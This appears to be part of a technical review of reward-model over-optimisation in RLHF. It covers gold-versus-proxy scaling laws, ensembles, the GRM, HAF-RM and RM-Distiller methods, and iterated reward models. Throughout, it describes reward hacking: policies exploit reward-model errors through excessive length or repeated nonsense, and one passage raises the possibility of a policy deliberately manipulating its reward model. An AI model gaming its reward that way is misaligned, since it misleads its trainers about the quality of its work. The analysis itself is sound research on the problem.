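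Preserving the backbone may also have a drawback. Christian and colleagues included GRM models in their comparison and found a striking difference between the Llama and Gemma versions even after more than 630,000 preference pairs, several times as many as had narrowed the gap in their own models. They think the text-generation regulariser may be responsible, but the GRM models also differed from theirs in training data and other settings, and had gone through a final round of ordinary preference training without the regulariser.

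The mechanism is plausible because a loss that preserves next-token predictions cannot separate a feature that helps to detect a false proof from one that makes "Freedom" a more likely answer than "Love". The KL term towards a frozen copy of the backbone would be the cleanest test of whether language ability matters, but it would tie the reward model to these leanings even more directly. Training the same Llama and Gemma backbones on the same pairs, with and without the text loss, would show how much of the difference the regulariser preserves.

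## Experiments that optimise a policy against the reward model

A reward model that ranks unfamiliar answers badly does harm only if a policy learns to exploit its mistakes. To study this, researchers optimise policies against different reward models and judge the resulting answers by a separate standard. GRM did well in these tests, but so did ensembles and a penalty on the scores, neither of which involves text generation.

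### A strong reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a gold reward model trained on human comparisons. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote two answers to each prompt. The researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels.

This design gives every answer a known "true" quality, so researchers can measure that quality at many levels of optimisation. But the gold model is only another reward model. If it and the proxy both score confident nonsense too highly, a policy can learn to produce it while both scores rise. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the design misses any difference between the labels and what people actually want. Another weakness, when testing the language-ability argument, is that the gold model also came from preference training, so any damage from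 such training could affect the standard used to judge quality.

Best-of-405 sampling has a KL divergence of about 5.0, calculated from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as 6.004 − 0.998. Each further unit of KL divergence requires almost three times as many answers.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold scores well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the initial policy is

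best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces them. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, and falls to zero when the KL divergence is 25. Halving β doubles the maximum gain and moves the peak to a KL divergence of 25. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), though its formula can't be right near d = 0, where the slope becomes infinite.

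The researchers chose these formulas by trial and error. They settled on the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores in new data with up to 60,000 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average, and noise accounts for the other 2. Selecting for a higher score therefore still raises the expected quality, but by half as much as the score.

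Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from familiar text. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. A policy can then write answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think failures of this kind account for most of β.

This suggests a more precise version of the language-ability argument. A text-generation loss should lower β if it helps a reward model judge strange text, but should mainly raise α if it only reduces random errors on ordinary answers. Fitting both coefficients for GRM and for an ordinary reward model would help separate these effects.

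### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, so larger models improved only through a lower β. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even their largest proxies did little better than chance.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gave better answers at the start than one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

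A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They found no simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model, in which the true qualities of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The data contain M comparisons, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K can then gain no more than

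σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

The first limit comes from how far the policy can move. The second comes from the number of relevant answers in the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which only a fraction p are relevant, and the number of random draws limits how good the best one can be expected to be. With p = 0.01 and 2,000 comparisons, the second limit is 3.7, so increasing the KL divergence beyond 3.7 brings no further gain. With 20,000 comparisons, this limit rises to 6.0.

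To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises by only 40% over the 500-fold increase in data. A formula using log M fitted almost as well; for the smallest proxy, its R² was 0.990, compared with 0.992 for √(log M).

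The theory assumes that comparing some answers reveals nothing about the others. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another through their hidden states, and the dispute is about whether training damages this ability. The theory therefore can't be used to predict how much a better backbone would help. But if adding data helps this slowly, a training change that makes better use of the same data could be valuable.

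### Ensembles

The standard alternative to changing how a reward model is trained is to train several reward models and compare their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same pairs, each with a different random initialisation of the reward head and a different data order.

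These experiments combined the scores of several reward models by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 3, 3 and 3, and another answer 2, 2 and 5. Both answers have a mean of 3, so they tie under the first method. Their lowest scores are 3 and 2. Their variances are 0 and 2, so subtracting half the variance from the mean also gives 3 and 2. The last two methods therefore favour the answer on which the reward models agree.

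With proxies of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training pairs, the improvement was about 75%. With these noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, but the other two ways of combining them did not.

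Under PPO, those two methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

None of these reward models had a text-generation loss, so protecting language ability is not necessary for preventing over-optimisation, at least at this scale. If preference training had removed the same essential knowledge from all five, comparing their scores could not have restored it. But the result is compatible with feature distortion, because a random reward head pushes the hidden states in a random direction. Different heads may therefore cause different errors, and an ensemble can detect errors that its members don't share.

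### GRM under best-of-n sampling and PPO

Yang and colleagues used the same design to test GRM. They trained proxies based on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B Instruct on 20,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, labelled by a gold model. The policy was always Gemma 2B. For best-of-n, it generated up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 test prompts.

With the 7B proxies, the answers that GRM selected reached an average gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. All scores started from 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that scores 1 point higher than another would be preferred 73% of the time, so the gain was substantial if the gold model's scores were well calibrated. The gold scores of some other methods levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 4, which corresponds to selecting from roughly 150 answers per prompt, while GRM's kept rising.

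PPO exploited the reward models more severely. Yang and colleagues trained the policy on 20,000 prompts without a KL penalty. With the ordinary reward models, the gold score began to fall early in training while the proxy score rose. With GRM, both scores rose. When the researchers reversed a random 25% of the preference labels, the gold score with GRM peaked above 1.0 and did not drop much afterwards, whereas over-optimisation got worse with most of the other methods.

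The gold model weakens the evidence from the 7B proxies because it probably shares some of their errors. Both were built on Mistral 7B Instruct and trained on data from Unified-Feedback, with the gold model trained on the whole dataset. GRM's regulariser keeps its hidden states suitable for predicting text, so it may also keep them closer to features that the gold model uses, whether or not those features indicate quality. GRM also did better with the Gemma proxies, which have a different backbone but still share the gold model's data source.

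The researchers also asked GPT-4o to compare the trained policies on 100 prompts.

| Reward model's backbone | GRM policy wins | Tie | Ordinary policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 73% | 6% | 21% |

These margins are too large to be chance, and GPT-4o was not used to train the reward models. This is the best evidence that GRM's advantage in policy training is real. However, the policies were compared after a full run of PPO, when the ordinary policies' gold scores had already peaked. A developer would probably have used a KL penalty or stopped earlier, which would have narrowed the gap. Comparing each policy at its highest gold score would be fairer.

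In the published examples, one policy trained on the lowest score of an ensemble answered a question about flying a kite by repeating a few meaningless words over and over. The ordinary policy answered "21 minutes" to a problem about cooking two potatoes for three minutes each. GRM's policy produced more sensible text, but it wasn't reliable. In a reply that Yang and colleagues describe as concise, it listed Fleetwood Mac and Bon Jovi among the artists on a small record label, though both bands recorded for other companies.

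Language models often assign high probability to a phrase once it has appeared several times, so a reward model with low next-token loss may not give repeated nonsense a low score. The SFT loss may instead help by giving the hidden states more training on what good answers look like.

Keeping an LM head does not by itself prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which Aouad and colleagues cite for the same pattern of quality rising and then falling.

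### Policies trained with HAF-RM and RM-Distiller

HAF-RM, which trains a reward head and an LM head on the same preferences, also improved best-of-n selection. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to choose among answers from its own backbone, and GPT-4-turbo ranked the same answers. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the reward model and GPT-4-turbo ranked the same answer first.

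| Method | Phi-2, best of 4 | Mistral 7B Instruct, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary loss | 27.4 | 16.0 |
| DPO alone | 22.9 | 12.8 |
| HAF-RM | 33.8 | 18.2 |

HAF-RM did best with both backbones, although the gain with Mistral was only about two points and it did worse than the ordinary loss on prompts from Chatbot Arena. These tests also applied very little optimisation pressure. Choosing the best of four answers gives a KL divergence of 0.6, and the best of eight gives 1.2, so the tests mostly measure how well a reward model ranks ordinary text.

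Liu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4 compare them after equal numbers of steps. On general chat, the HAF-RM policy's win rate increased throughout training, as one would expect if the ordinary reward model was easier to exploit. On safety, the HAF-RM policy was clearly ahead mainly in the middle of training. The researchers think the two policies differed little later in training because both had learned to avoid harmful answers. They also clipped the reward scores to between −3 and 3, which limits how much a policy can gain from any single overrated answer.

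RM-Distiller has the most extensive policy tests. Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO and with two newer algorithms, GRPO and DAPO, which compare several answers to the same prompt. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, which estimates how often a judge prefers a policy's answers to fixed reference answers, correcting for answer length. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate was 8.9%.

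| Training prompts | Algorithm | Ordinary loss | RM-Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | PPO | 14.3 | 16.9 |
| HH-RLHF | GRPO | 17.9 | 20.1 |
| HH-RLHF | DAPO | 18.3 | 20.5 |
| ShareGPT | PPO | 13.8 | 16.2 |
| ShareGPT | GRPO | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| ShareGPT | DAPO | 17.5 | 20.2 |

RM-Distiller was 1.9 to 2.7 points ahead in every comparison. Switching from PPO to GRPO with the ordinary reward model had a larger effect, raising the win rate by about four points.

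None of these runs isolates the effect of the text-generation loss, because they compare an ordinary reward model with the complete method, which also uses edited answers and the teacher's score gaps. These two components accounted for most of the method's improvement on reward-model benchmarks. GPT-4o was also both the teacher for these reward models and the judge of the final policies. The RM-Distiller reward model learned to predict GPT-4o's answers, so policies trained against it may have moved towards GPT-4o's preferences as well as towards better answers.

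The results also give only one score for each finished policy, which doesn't show whether quality had started to fall during training. RM-Distiller may therefore have produced a better reward signal from the beginning without being harder to exploit.

### Shorter answers without a text-generation loss

Hong and colleagues optimised policies against reward models trained with their penalty on the average score in a batch. They used RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of other answers to the same prompt. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty made the policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 about 40% shorter and increased its win rate by 7%.

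Writing long answers is one of the most common ways for a policy to exploit a reward model, so a policy that wins more often with much shorter answers has probably relied less on length. This fits the earlier finding that the penalty made reward models less dependent on style.

Centring the scores on zero can't directly explain the result, because RLOO subtracts the average score of the other answers from each answer's score, so adding a constant to all the scores has no effect. The penalty must have changed how the reward model scored answers relative to one another, without any training loss for predicting text.

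### Ranking accuracy and resistance to exploitation

Benchmark accuracy is an average over pairs of answers, whereas optimisation favours the answers with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives an enormous score to one bad answer in every hundred. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the model's accuracy is at least 98%. Best-of-4 sampling would return a bad answer about 4% of the time, and best-of-405 sampling about 98% of the time.

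Accuracy still gives some information about a reward model's robustness to optimisation. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or through more data. They found weak evidence for this using best-of-1,000 sampling. But their reward models all used the same architecture and the same kind of loss, so the result may not extend to different training methods.

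A training method that raises a reward model's benchmark accuracy need not lead to a better policy. With Mistral 7B and 40,000 pairs, label smoothing raised RewardBench accuracy from 68.2% to 72.1%. But in Yang and colleagues' policy tests, both best-of-n and PPO heavily exploited the smoothed reward model, and the gold score fell quickly as the proxy score rose. The benchmark and policy tests used separately trained reward models, so these results do not prove that the same model was both more accurate and less robust.

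In HAF-RM's experiments with Mistral Instruct, DPO alone ranked familiar pairs more accurately than the ordinary reward loss (75.9% against 73.2%), but its choices among eight new answers were hardly better than random. POLAR without its ranking pre-training was also competitive at predicting preferences but less useful for training a policy.

Some exploitation would remain even if a reward model generalised perfectly. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes over-optimisation as a problem of measurement, not generalisation. If human judges tend to prefer confident, wordy answers, a reward model that reproduces their judgements everywhere will reward those traits, and better language ability would not correct that. Gao and colleagues' explanation of the falling gold score involves poor generalisation, because the labels in their experiments always matched the gold standard. Both problems can occur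 with ordinary preference data.

GRM's policy results could therefore come from better accuracy, more robust scores on strange text, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by training the ordinary reward model on extra preference data until it matched GRM's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs, then optimising the same policy against each model. If GRM still resisted over-optimisation better, the text-generation loss would be helping in a way that accuracy doesn't measure.

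### Updating the reward model during policy training

Developers can keep collecting new data instead of building a reward model that can accurately score text far from its training data. They optimise the policy for a while, gather preferences about its latest answers, train a new reward model and repeat. The policy then never moves very far from text that the current reward model was trained on.

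Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning formula. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain is βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, a single reward model gives a gain of 3.1, and four successive ones give 7.3. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances are additive. It can't hold for an unlimited number of stages, since the gain would keep growing with each added stage, without limit.

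In this formula, updating the reward model only offsets the losses from β, which come mainly from unfamiliar text. It doesn't improve α, so it doesn't reduce random errors in the scores. It also can't remove a bias that human judges repeat in every round, and the new labels add to the cost.

Regularly updating the reward model would reduce the need for a text-generation loss, because the policy's answers would stay close to the reward model's training data. But if the language-ability argument is right, repeatedly training the same reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss would damage its language ability more each round, and restarting from the original backbone each time should work better. Comparing the two procedures on the same preference data would test the argument under conditions close to actual policy training.

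### Small policies and short answers

The policies in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters and mostly answered single prompts. Yang and colleagues limited answers during PPO to 512 tokens, and Liu and colleagues to 128. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged 4-billion-parameter model instead of training a policy.

It is therefore unclear whether present-day policies would over-optimise more or less. A stronger policy may start with better answers and so need less optimisation, but it may also find errors that a small policy would never reach. Gao and colleagues found that the larger of their two policies did not over-optimise more, but they caution that their laws may no longer hold once a policy can deliberately manipulate its reward model. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make over-optimisation worse, though they didn't test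 any.

An agent's reward may also depend on a long series of actions and their results, which a reward model has to interpret to score them. The backbone's abilities could therefore matter more than they do for short chat answers. A loss that preserves the ability to write such answers might not preserve the abilities needed to score an agent.
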